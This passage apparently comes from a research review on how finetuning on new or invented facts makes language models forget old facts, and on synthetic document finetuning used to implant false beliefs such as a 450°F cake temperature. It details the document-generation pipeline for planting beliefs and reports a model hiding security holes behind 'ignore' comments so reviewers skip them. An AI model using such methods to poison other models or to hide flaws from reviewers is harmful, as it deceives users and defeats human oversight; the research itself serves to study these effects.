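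The model develops useful attention patterns during the plateau. Attention is the mechanism that transformers, the usual design for language models, use to carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To recall a person's university, the model has to carry information from the person's name to the place where the university comes next. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with attention patterns copied from a model that had already passed the plateau, the plateau disappeared. The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others, although too much imbalance slowed learning about the people who appeared rarely.

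They also tested the model on 16,000 invented people who were not in the training data. The universities of these people are random, so the best possible prediction is still 1/200 for each. If $K$ is the number of possible values and $p$ the model's probabilities for them, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}] = \ln K + \mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform} \,\|\, p)$$

The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far $p$ is from an even spread. It is zero when the model gives every value the same probability and positive otherwise. A model that puts 50% on one university and spreads the rest evenly over the other 199 has an expected loss of 5.96, instead of the 5.30 it would have with an even spread, because it is 50% confident in an answer that is right only 0.5% of the time.

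The loss for people outside the training data rose above the baseline shortly after the plateau, just as the model began to learn about the people in it. This directly measures miscalibration, which the theorem by Kalai and Vempala does not cover because it concerns the errors of calibrated models. The model was still less confident about strangers than about people it had trained on, so its probabilities gave some indication of which answers to trust.

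### New people displace old ones

Zucchet and colleagues then took a model that had learned the biographies of 64,000 people and finetuned it on biographies of new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The damage was greater with more new people. Mixing the old biographies into the finetuning data restored some of the lost knowledge but didn't prevent the initial drop.

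Further training does not always have this effect. In another run, a model had seen 8,000 of its 128,000 people eight times as often as the rest, and it knew only about half of the facts about the others. Finetuning on the less frequent people raised that share to nearly 70%, without a rapid collapse. The problem therefore seems to come from finetuning on people the model has never seen.

Zucchet and colleagues found that training on new people barely changed the model's attention patterns, which they had suspected it might disrupt. The disruption more likely occurs in the feed-forward layers, which process each token's activations separately and seem to store many of a model's facts. A tiny network with one feed-forward layer and no attention reproduced the main results when it learned 8,192 arbitrary pairs and then some new ones. The finetuned language model still gave some correct answers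 about the original people even when its loss on them had risen to about the level of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

### Lost facts in a pretrained model

These small models had learned only biographies. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied the question in an ordinary pretrained model. They started from the common conjecture that finetuning a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to state things its knowledge doesn't support. They found that such finetuning made the model give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly.

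Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reconstructed this experiment to find the cause. They asked their main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, for facts such as the country of a town or the original language of a book. They asked each question 20 times, with different example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never did.

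The model was finetuned on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested on other known facts held out of training. The unknown facts were true statements derived from Wikipedia, but they were as new to the model as invented ones would be. Here, a hallucination means only a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before finetuning.

In the first one or two passes over the data, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it then learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell by about 15 points, and it stopped falling at 78%, when the model had learned nearly all the new facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left out the unknown facts, the final accuracy was 96%, so training on the format alone did not reduce accuracy on the held-out facts.

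Two larger models, with seven and eight billion weights, lost fewer facts, ending at 85 to 86% accuracy, compared with 95 to 97% when they trained only on known facts. In all three models, accuracy fell more on facts the model had known less reliably. For the smallest model, accuracy on facts it had sometimes answered correctly fell from about 64% to 43%.

Training only on known facts can also do harm. Some facts were so weakly stored that the model rarely gave them as its first answer, and its accuracy on them was about 15 to 17% before finetuning. Training on known facts alone lowered that accuracy to 4 or 5%, while training on a mixture of known and unknown facts left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on easy facts may make difficult ones harder to retrieve.

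In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues built a dataset of biographies to study the same effect across several types of knowledge, using both reasoning tasks and direct questions. They consider its mechanism poorly understood.

### Imitation, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations, which make different predictions:

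- **Imitation:** Every finetuning example contains an answer, including those about things the model doesn't know. The model may learn to answer regardless of whether it has any basis for doing so. All kinds of unknown facts should then cause similar damage.
- **Limited capacity:** New facts take up space and push out old ones. The damage should then depend on the number of new facts and spread widely over the old ones.
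- **Interference:** New facts change the model's representations of similar things. The damage should then depend on how much the new names resemble the old ones.

In their tests, Kaplan and colleagues assigned each invented place to a real country and trained the model on between 1,000 and a million of these facts, using the same question format throughout. A program created some of the place names by cutting real ones into tokens and recombining them, so that Bergamo and Pasadena produced "Bergadena". Other places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

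The model learned all the new facts in every case. With a million name-like places, accuracy on held-out real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by 0 to 4 points at every size. Replacing the countries with invented names or codes made little difference, and at a million facts the drop stayed between 38 and 41 points for name-like places and at about 4 for identifiers.

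Kaplan and colleagues also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a name-like place with pieces of an identifier. Before finetuning, they measured how similar the model's representations of these names were to those of real cities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. They then trained the model on 10,000 places of each kind:

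| Kind of invented name | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are hard to reconcile with a simple capacity limit, because a model that had run out of space should also lose old facts when it stores a million identifiers. The evidence against imitation is weaker. Identifiers look so unlike towns that the model could learn to guess at identifiers and still treat towns as before. The held-out facts were also ones the model knew well. They can show that it began to give wrong answers about familiar places, but not whether it began to guess more often about places it had never known, which imitation could still explain.

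The results for names fit the experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, whose invented people all had common first, middle and last names. New people therefore shared many name tokens with the old ones, and Kaplan and colleagues found the most forgetting under this condition. This means that a realistic fake record in training data can do more damage than an obviously artificial one.

### Facts as an associative memory

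Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with a simplified picture of how a model stores facts. In this picture, each subject $x$, such as Milan, has a key $k_x$, a list of numbers that represents its name. Each possible answer $y$, such as Italy, has a direction $u_y$. The memory is a matrix $W$ that adds up one product for each stored fact, and the score of an answer depends on the subject's key:

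$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)} k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score. Similar names have keys that point in similar directions, so facts about them affect one another. If all keys were at right angles to one another, each fact would affect only its own subject.

Now suppose the model takes one training step on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a_j$. The score of an answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ changes by approximately

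$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\, u_y^\top (u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j) \times k_j^\top k_h$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average of the answer directions, weighted by the model's current probabilities. The factor $k_j^\top k_h$ is the overlap between the two names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore raises the score of Greece for Milan as well. With enough changes of this kind, a wrong country can overtake Italy. An identifier produces a push of the same strength, but its overlap with Milan is small.

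The effects of many new facts partly cancel, and what remains is a random fluctuation. Its size depends on the sum of the squared overlaps, $S_h$. Under several simplifying assumptions, the probability of losing the old fact is

$$\Pr[\text{forget } h] \approx g\!\left(\frac{m_h}{\eta\sqrt{S_h/d}}\right), \qquad S_h = \sum_j (k_j^\top k_h)^2$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function, $d$ is the number of dimensions and $m_h$ is the lead of the correct answer over its closest rival before finetuning. Facts with a small lead are easier to lose, which fits the larger losses among facts the model knew less reliably.

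The formula ranks the four kinds of name correctly when the number of facts is the same. It gives a wrong result for different numbers of facts if the similarities in the table are used as the overlaps. A million identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give an $S_h$ of about 200,000, while 10,000 name-like places with a similarity of 0.71 give about 5,000. The identifiers should therefore cause more forgetting, but they caused about 4 points and the name-like places about 10. The relevant overlap may be much smaller than the measured similarity, for instance because part of the similarity is common to all text and doesn't favor any particular country. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it explains the role of similar names better than the role of their number.

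### Learning new facts without losing old ones

A model can keep more of its old facts if training also penalizes changes in its predictions. Kaplan and colleagues used a method called self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy as a teacher. They then trained the model on all the facts with the loss

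$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$$

The task loss is the usual next-token loss. The distillation loss grows as the model's next-token probabilities move away from the teacher's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The model can still learn a new fact, but changing its other predictions along the way raises the distillation loss.

Another remedy is to train only the attention layers and freeze the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues also tried a LoRA adapter, which matters because so many experiments with fake records use one. These are the results for the 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts:

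| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA adapter, best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| No unknown facts in training | none | 95.8% |

With self-distillation, accuracy ends about 2 points below the 93% peak, compared with 15 points for ordinary finetuning, and the model still learns nearly all the new facts. However, it ends 5 points below a model that never saw the unknown facts. The adapter gives much less protection. Penalties on changes to the weights also leave accuracy between 78 and 84%, unless they are strong enough to prevent the model from learning the new facts.

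The self-distillation results support the interference explanation. In the experiment with 10,000 name-like places, preserving the teacher's probabilities for only its 76 most likely tokens at each position reduced the loss of old facts from about 10 points to 3. Preserving the probabilities of 76 random tokens had no effect. Ordinary finetuning on name-like places also shifted the model's internal representations of real places by about 11% on a scale based on cosine similarity. The shift was only about 5% with self-distillation or random identifiers, and most of that came from learning the question format.

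Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model learns almost no new ones. This is useful when the finetuning data is meant to teach a skill and its facts don't matter. But in the two larger models, training all the attention weights still caused too much forgetting, so Kaplan and colleagues had to train only one type of attention weight.

They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses. Few of these examples state isolated facts, so this experiment is closer to normal finetuning. Accuracy on known facts started at 82% and ended at 79.5% after ordinary finetuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% when only the attention layers changed. The differences are in the expected direction but small. The test had 229 questions, so the model got about six fewer right after ordinary finetuning. Some of the gains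 probably come from learning the format, since even ordinary finetuning reached 86.9% before accuracy declined.

### Invented people that improve accuracy

Training on fictional people can also reduce a model's false statements. In *Fictitious Synthetic Data Can Improve LLM Factuality via Prerequisite Learning*, Liu, Jaakkola and colleagues (2024) wanted to teach a model a skill, such as writing biographies, without also teaching it to make up facts. If a training example gives the birth year of someone who was not in the model's earlier training data, the model may learn to produce a plausible year for anyone missing from that data. Liu and colleagues therefore taught the model the facts before training it on the skill.

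Their method uses two LoRA adapters. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, it works as follows:

1. Train a knowledge adapter, $\Delta_{\text{know}}$, on many paraphrased statements about invented people.
2. Freeze this adapter and train a skill adapter, $\Delta_{\text{skill}}$, to write biographies of the same people. The model now computes with $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{know}} + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$, so the facts it needs are already there.
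3. Remove the knowledge adapter and use $\theta_0 + \Delta_{\text{skill}}$ to write about real people.

For biographies, several knowledge adapters contained different facts about the same people. One might contain only the birth year of a fictional Avery Linwood, and another only her birthplace. The skill adapter had to work with all of them, so it had to use the facts in the current knowledge adapter rather than memorize one biography of Linwood. This requires invented people, because a model may have already learned a real person's birthplace in pretraining.

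In a test of the method, Llama-3-8B wrote biographies of 183 real people, and each claim was checked against Wikipedia. With the two adapters, 45.3% of the claims were correct, compared with 32.7% after ordinary finetuning on real biographies. Finetuning directly on the invented biographies, without the knowledge adapter, gave 15.4%. That last run used the two-adapter method's training settings instead of settings chosen for direct finetuning, so the result may exaggerate the harm.

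Part of the improvement comes from making fewer claims. The two-adapter model made 16.0 per biography and the ordinary one 20.8. Given their accuracies, both made roughly seven correct claims, but the two-adapter model made about nine false ones and the ordinary model about 14. When Liu and colleagues compared models that wrote biographies of similar length, their method was still the most accurate. Accuracy rose less for descriptions of medical topics (from 69.9 to 74.4%) and for short questions (from 46.4 to 47.9%).

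To check that the skill adapter used the knowledge adapter, they made two new knowledge adapters that contradicted each other. One described a fictional Mira Telka as an astrophysicist, and the other described her as an architect. The model gave the answer that matched the knowledge adapter in use about 95% of the time, although the skill adapter's training data had never included these people.

Removing the knowledge adapter also removed the invented facts. Without it, the model correctly answered 4.0% of questions about the invented people in its training data, almost the same as a model trained only on real data. A model that Liu and colleagues finetuned directly on the invented facts answered 58% correctly. More invented data improved the two-adapter model further but made direct finetuning worse.

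These results do not show whether imitation or interference causes the harm. Liu and colleagues designed the method to prevent imitation, but it should also reduce interference, because the skill adapter has few new facts to learn and the adapter that contains the new facts is removed before the model answers questions about real people.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Liu and colleagues used the same approach to teach a model to decline questions. They left some invented facts out of the knowledge adapter and changed the answers about those facts in the skill training to "I don't know".

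The results differed little from those of a method that trains the model to decline real questions it cannot answer. On questions the model could answer, correct answers rose from 53.2 to 54.9%, and unnecessary refusals fell from 35.5 to 33.6%, still about a third. The other 11% or so of responses to these questions, with either method, were presumably wrong answers. On questions the model could not answer, "I don't know" responses rose from 85.3 to 85.6%.

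In another version, they varied how many paraphrases of each invented fact the knowledge adapter saw. The skill adapter learned to answer plainly when there were many, to begin with "I think it might be" when there were fewer, and to decline when there were very few or none. On questions about real people and things, the model generally answered more confidently when the subject's Wikipedia page had more visitors. So the expressions of doubt it had learned entirely from fictional people carried over to real ones. Page views are only a rough indication of what a model knows, so this test doesn't measure calibration.

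### Calibration after learning new facts

A model can lose facts without becoming miscalibrated. Suppose it answers 93% of questions correctly with an average confidence of 93%, and finetuning then reduces its accuracy to 78%. If its average confidence also falls to 78%, because it is less confident on the questions it now gets wrong, it remains well calibrated. If its confidence stays at 93%, it is overconfident by an average of 15 points. Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy but did not compare confidence with accuracy, so their results fit both possibilities.

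In the finetuning experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, the loss on the original people rose to roughly that of a model with no knowledge of individuals, although the finetuned model still answered some questions correctly. A calibrated model that retains useful knowledge must have a lower loss than one with none, so the finetuned model was miscalibrated. Either it was too unsure of the facts it still had, or it was so confident in its wrong answers that they canceled the benefit of the correct ones.

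Such errors could be large. Suppose the model still names the right university for 30% of people, with almost complete confidence. The loss on the other 70% must then average about 7.6 for the overall average to be 5.3. This corresponds to giving the correct university a probability of about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in 200 for random guessing.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, measured expected calibration error (ECE) after finetuning on known and unknown material. They trained Llama3-8B on multiple-choice questions from OpenBookQA, keeping the number of questions constant while varying the mixture from entirely unknown to entirely known. Calibration worsened as the share of known questions increased, and one known question in five was enough to have an effect.

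This seems to happen because the model has little to learn from questions it can already answer. Its accuracy stopped improving after about 200 steps, but training continued to raise its confidence. On questions outside the training set, its average confidence was above 85% for both right and wrong answers. When it trained on questions it couldn't already answer, accuracy and confidence increased together, and its confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

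This result and Kaplan and colleagues' finding that known facts were the safer training data in their experiment could both hold for the same model, because they concern different properties. Training on known material may preserve the model's facts but make it overconfident, and training on new material may do the opposite. It is too early to conclude this about invented people, because Wang and colleagues used real questions and did not measure calibration on facts that the model had lost. A person can often work out the answer to a multiple-choice question from general knowledge, but not the birthplace of an invented person.

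Removing the known questions does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one set of questions and worsened on another. They had more success with a method that estimates during training which examples the model already knows and discourages extra confidence only on those. It reduced the ECE of Llama3-8B by an average of 57% compared with ordinary finetuning, without reducing accuracy.

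The choice of starting model also affects such measurements, because post-training already worsens calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports this for three ways of asking about confidence, regardless of the chat format. A test run only after finetuning therefore cannot show how much of the miscalibration is new. Measuring an invented town's effect on calibration would require recording the model's confidence in its answers about real towns before and after it learned about the invented one, which none of these experiments did.

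## A false baking temperature taught through thousands of documents

The claim that cakes bake at 450°F contradicts what a model has already learned, unlike facts about an invented town, so a few sentences are unlikely to instill it. Wang, Griffin and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents instead in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (2025). They wanted a reliable way to give a model a chosen false belief, for example by replacing what it has learned about making a poison with a recipe that doesn't work. In October 2025, Slocum and colleagues refined the method and tested it more thoroughly. Later experiments have reused both their version of the method and their tests.

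### From one description to 40,000 documents

The pipeline starts with a "universe context", a description of a world in which the claim is true. In the world of the cake claim, professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, use frozen butter, and add a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract to the batter, along with olive oil, vinegar and boiling water. The description runs to several paragraphs because the claim alone leaves too many details open. For instance, a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law doesn't specify whether a year on Earth is still the same length, and without a shared description, different documents might give different answers.

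A language model then summarizes the description as a list of key facts. For each key fact, it works through four steps:

1. List the types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles.
2. Turn each type into several specific ideas for documents.
3. Write several full documents for each idea.
4. Criticize each document and rewrite it to be more realistic and more consistent with the description.

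Wang and colleagues first reported that the fourth step, rewriting the drafts, made a dramatic difference. They corrected this in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context, so some drafts were inconsistent with it, and rewriting had repaired them. With the bug fixed, rewriting helps only modestly. Slocum and colleagues also found that one round of rewriting helped, but a second round made no difference or slightly weakened the belief.

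The documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million tokens. Generating them cost about $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku and would cost about $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano.

### The tag and the web pages

Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a finished assistant with 70 billion weights, on these documents with the ordinary next-token loss. They used a LoRA adapter of rank 64, so one of its two thin matrices has 64 columns and the other has 64 rows. A rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, did much worse after one pass over the documents but also implanted strong beliefs after ten passes.

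The researchers mixed the 40,000 synthetic documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and put a short marker, called the document tag, before each synthetic one. The tag was part of the model's input, but they excluded it from the loss so that the model wasn't trained to generate it.

Without these two additions, the model brings up the implanted claim when nobody has asked about it. Another claim was that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results. Models trained on this claim could mention the drug in advice on writing a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson, or on choosing a career in healthcare policy.

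This happens because the training documents are all about the same topic. A model that trains only on baking documents can lower its loss by making words about baking more likely everywhere. Doing so raises its loss on ordinary web pages, since few of them are about baking. The tag lets the model lower its loss on both by making those words more likely only after the tag. The model still learns the false claim, and gives 450°F in conversations that contain no tag.

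Slocum and colleagues also told models that they had recently been trained on something false and asked what it was. Some models trained without the tag or the web pages could name the topic. They named it about as often when asked about something true, so their answers probably reflected the topic's prominence rather than doubt about it. The web pages made such answers less common, and the tag almost eliminated them.

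The final models still mentioned the topic somewhat more often than the original model did. They also often revealed the claim when asked whether they had any surprising beliefs, apparently because the synthetic documents use words for surprise far more often than web pages do. These results don't show whether the tag also protects a model's unrelated beliefs.

### Twenty-four false claims

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 claims, training a separate model for each. They sorted the claims into four classes by how plausible they expected a model to find them. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends.

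| Class | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the knowledge cutoff | 5 | The uprising against Syria's Assad government in December 2024 failed |
| Event before the knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and uses it to seal its own cracks |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

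The cake claim belongs to the egregious class, along with the claims that the Berlin Wall was a hoax by Western intelligence and that 2 + 2 has different answers in different places. Those two claims are much stranger than the cake claim, so the class average is only a rough guide to how well models learned the false baking temperature.

### Using the claim in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of test to check whether models applied the claims beyond repeating them. In the first, the model did practical tasks, such as writing the code for a smart oven or a web page with a recipe. In the second, it answered questions about a claim's causal implications that didn't mention the claim, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for hot equipment. In the third, it made rough numerical estimates (Fermi estimates), such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on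 how long the ovens last and therefore on how hot they run.

SDF models used the implanted claims in all three tests, though they used egregious ones less in practical tasks. The training could also affect answers to distantly related questions, as when a model trained on the inverse cube law changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

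One of the subtle claims was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that match Fibonacci ratios, which a fictional Dr. Elena Marconi supposedly discovered in 2018. When asked to fix a trading program, the SDF model built this theory into the code and cited Marconi. The user had already mentioned that traders seem to cluster their orders around certain percentage levels, so the theory was an obvious thing to bring up. The model's answer to whether a finance degree should include more psychology is better evidence. It recommended more psychology, citing Marconi's research and some equally fictional brain scans.

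A model that had only read the claim in its prompt gave nearly the same answer about the degree. These three tests therefore show that a model can use a claim, but not that it believes it.

### How the answers were scored

Claude 4 Sonnet judged each answer by comparing it with a true and a false description of the topic. If $F$ answers fit the false description and $T$ fit the true one, the reported belief rate is

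$$\text{belief rate} = \frac{F}{F+T}$$

The formula leaves out ambiguous answers, so a model that gives the false answer 40 times, the true answer 10 times and an ambiguous one 50 times scores 80%. The score doesn't measure how confident the model is in any one answer.

The judge's instructions also differed between tests. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers rely on 450°F, 10 rely on 350°F, and 60 don't involve a baking temperature. The judge had to count those 60 as agreeing with the true description in the causal implications test, which gives a belief rate of 30%, but as ambiguous in the numerical estimates test, which gives 75% (30 of 40). Comparing two methods on the same test is therefore much safer than comparing results from different tests.

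For events after the knowledge cutoff, a high score is weak evidence that the documents changed anything, because the original model often gave the false version without being trained on them. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad government, so a model that knew nothing about them would tend to guess that they hadn't happened. The scores also exclude open-ended questions that the models declined because the events were too recent, which were about 20% for the SDF models and about 50% for the original model.

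### Holding the claim under challenge

To test robustness, Slocum and colleagues started with plain open-ended questions and then added pressure. In one test, they used the system prompt (the instructions a model reads before a conversation) to tell the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This lowered the belief rate of SDF models only slightly, while prompted models often stopped asserting the claim.

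When asked about Kansas after the warning, the SDF model still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered that it had failed. In reality, 59% of voters rejected it.

In the self-critique test, the researchers showed a model an answer that contained the false claim and asked what was wrong with it. The SDF models usually missed the falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible claims. The Kansas model raised a confused point about when an abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed. Telling a model that another model had written the answer sometimes helped it find the error.

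In the third test, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim for four turns. SDF models generally kept their position and defended it with details from the universe context, while prompted models often backed down. But the published debate about Kansas is not a very hard test, because Claude never mentions that the voters had rejected the amendment. It argues instead that such a close vote could hardly have had such immediate legal effects.

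The researchers also confronted SDF models with facts that were incompatible with the implanted claim. The models often gave a vague answer about the need for nuance and continued to accept both. When Wang and colleagues finetuned their SDF models on mathematical reasoning, an unrelated subject, belief in the implanted claims did not decline.

Search results had a much larger effect. When a simulated web search returned the true description, belief in the implanted claim fell substantially. But when the search returned the false description to the original model, which started with the correct belief, that model moved about as far toward the false claim in most classes. The drop therefore mainly shows how strongly search results influence models. It is still a problem for anyone who wants an implanted belief to last, because an agent with web access could look up a cake recipe at any time.

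### Belief or pretense

A model might pass some of these tests by only pretending to believe the false description. To check this, Slocum and colleagues instructed the original model to pretend it was true. The model scored well on open-ended questions and on multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option, so those tests can't distinguish belief from pretense.

The pretending model did poorly when the researchers also told it to scrutinize its reasoning, and it dropped many of the claims in situations where a false answer would cause real harm. In these situations, SDF models kept to the subtle claims and the events before the knowledge cutoff much more often, so they were probably not just pretending, at least for moderately plausible claims.

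### Longer reasoning

A model with more time to think might notice that 450°F conflicts with everything else it knows about cakes. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They implanted six claims, two from each class except events after the cutoff. They then lengthened the reasoning in four ways:

- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought
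- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- asking the model to think for a period between five seconds and a full working day
- forcing it to use an exact number of tokens

All the prompts also told the model to consider whether its knowledge was reliable and whether it contradicted other facts.

None of the four methods consistently reduced belief in the false claims. In one example, the model wrote nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning, including that 350°F is common advice, and still settled on 450°F. Models switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of their reasoning traces. When they did, they usually switched to the true version for egregious claims and to the false version for more plausible ones.

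The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens, less than a thousand words, because beyond that the model only repeated itself. We therefore can't conclude much about models that can reason productively for much longer. Slocum and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning has not rewarded models for questioning what they firmly believe. If so, a future model trained to question its beliefs might recover the right temperature.

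### Putting the claim in the prompt

Prompting takes far less compute than SDF. To give it a fair test, the researchers had Claude 4.5 Sonnet write 20 system prompts for each claim, designed to be as convincing as possible, and kept the one that worked best. In the tests above, the prompted models used the claims about as readily as SDF models but gave them up under pressure.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* applies a stricter standard, which reveals the difference even when the model isn't challenged. An answer counts as belief only if the model uses the claim without naming the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. An ordinary Qwen3-8B with the claim in its prompt scored close to zero on all the tests of use because it almost always mentioned where the claim came from. Slocum and colleagues didn't apply this condition, which probably helped prompting score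 about as well as SDF on those tests.

The same paper describes a way to combine the two methods. Researchers trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim stated before it. When they then put a new claim in the same position, the model behaved similarly to one trained on that claim with SDF, without further training. On simple questions about new claims, the belief rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. The new claims came from the same generator as the training claims, which probably made the task easier. When challenged, this model held to its claims better than an ordinary prompted model but less well than models trained on a single claim with SDF.

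### Editing the weights directly

Slocum and colleagues also tried AlphaEdit, a method that changes a stored fact without training on documents. It treats a weight matrix $W$ as the kind of memory that Kaplan and colleagues describe, in which a subject's key $k$ leads to a stored value. To replace 350°F with 450°F, the method looks for a change $\Delta$ that satisfies, as closely as possible,

$$(W + \Delta)\,k = v_{450}, \qquad \Delta K_0 = 0$$

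where $v_{450}$ is the value for the new temperature and the columns of $K_0$ are keys for other knowledge, which the researchers collected from 20,000 Wikipedia passages. The second condition keeps the edit from affecting that knowledge.

The edited models did poorly on nearly everything. An edit often implanted one aspect of a claim but didn't produce a coherent set of beliefs, and editing the same fact many times with different wording didn't consistently improve the results.

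Part of the reason is that AlphaEdit suits facts with a short subject and a short object, like the capital of France. The researchers had to break each universe context into such sentences. "The amendment passed by 52%–48%" is short enough, but it doesn't identify the amendment. If the sentence also contains the state, the year and the subject of the vote, the key represents all those words, not just the amendment. The comparison shows that this kind of editing is a poor way to implant a story, but it is less informative about single facts.

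### Why an inverse cube law holds less well

SDF worked least well on egregious claims. As with the inverse cube law, models could use such a claim and still reject it when asked to critique it. The models did worst on a test that presents the true and false descriptions side by side and asks which is more likely to be true. Neither SDF nor prompting produced high belief in egregious claims on this test. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, scores on the same test fell steadily with each less plausible class of claims.

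An inverse cube law conflicts with much more than a formula in a textbook. For a planet in a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a star of mass $M$, the false law gives

$$\frac{GMm}{r^3} = \frac{mv^2}{r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{\sqrt{GM}}{r} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{2\pi r}{v} \propto r^2$$

where $m$ is the planet's mass, $v$ its speed and $T$ the length of its year. Under the real law, $T$ is proportional to $r^{1.5}$. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last about 27 Earth years under the false law. It actually lasts about 12, as the model has read many times. The synthetic documents can explain away some of these conflicts, but there are too many to cover. By contrast, few other facts depend on the result of a vote in Kansas.

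This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. Slocum and colleagues did show that the original model's probabilities predict success. Before training, they measured how much probability the model gave to the false option in two-option questions. Across the 24 claims, this probability accounted for around 60% of the variation in most of the belief scores. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 were a weaker predictor.

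A model can also act on a claim that it recognizes as false. Wang and colleagues implanted the claim that human reviewers always skip code that follows an "ignore" comment. When Claude 3.5 Haiku compared the true and false descriptions, it almost always recognized the claim as false. But when a system prompt instructed it to hide security holes in its code, it sometimes placed "ignore" comments above them, as if it expected reviewers to skip that code. Stating the claim in the system prompt had the same effect, so SDF wasn't needed in this case.

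### Which documents work

To find out what makes a document effective, Slocum and colleagues started with a deliberately poor collection of documents that contradicted the universe context in places, referred to the claim only vaguely and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as an unfilled placeholder for a name. They then had Claude revise the collection in several ways, each addressing a different weakness. Making the documents consistent with the universe context helped a lot, as did stating the claim more directly. Making them more realistic helped much less.

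Other results suggest that realism is not essential. When asked, the original Llama model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, but it still learned from them. Claude judged the revised documents *more* obviously synthetic than the drafts, although the revised ones implanted beliefs better. Changing the apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents had little effect. Wang and colleagues compared synthetic documents with real news articles about events after the knowledge cutoff. With equal numbers of tokens, the synthetic documents taught the events about as well as the articles, and sometimes better.

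Diversity has a more specific effect. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents were paraphrases of the universe context. Diversity hardly affected how models answered direct questions about the claim, but models trained on more diverse documents were much better at using it in other tasks. A model can apparently learn to answer "450°F" from paraphrases alone, but seeing the claim in many settings helps it use the figure in a maintenance budget. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on invented people likewise needed varied biographies.

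The number of documents matters most for implausible claims. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. By 10,000, it was high for subtle claims and events before the cutoff, but for egregious claims it kept rising with more documents. Repeating a small collection partly made up for having fewer documents. With the same amount of training but only 2,000 different documents, belief in the more plausible claims stayed high, but belief in the "ignore" comment fell from 80% to 50%.

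Invented conversations in which an assistant gives the false baking advice worked as well as documents, as long as the model trained on both sides of the conversation. Training only on the assistant's replies, which is the usual practice, implanted weaker beliefs.

### Larger models and repeated runs

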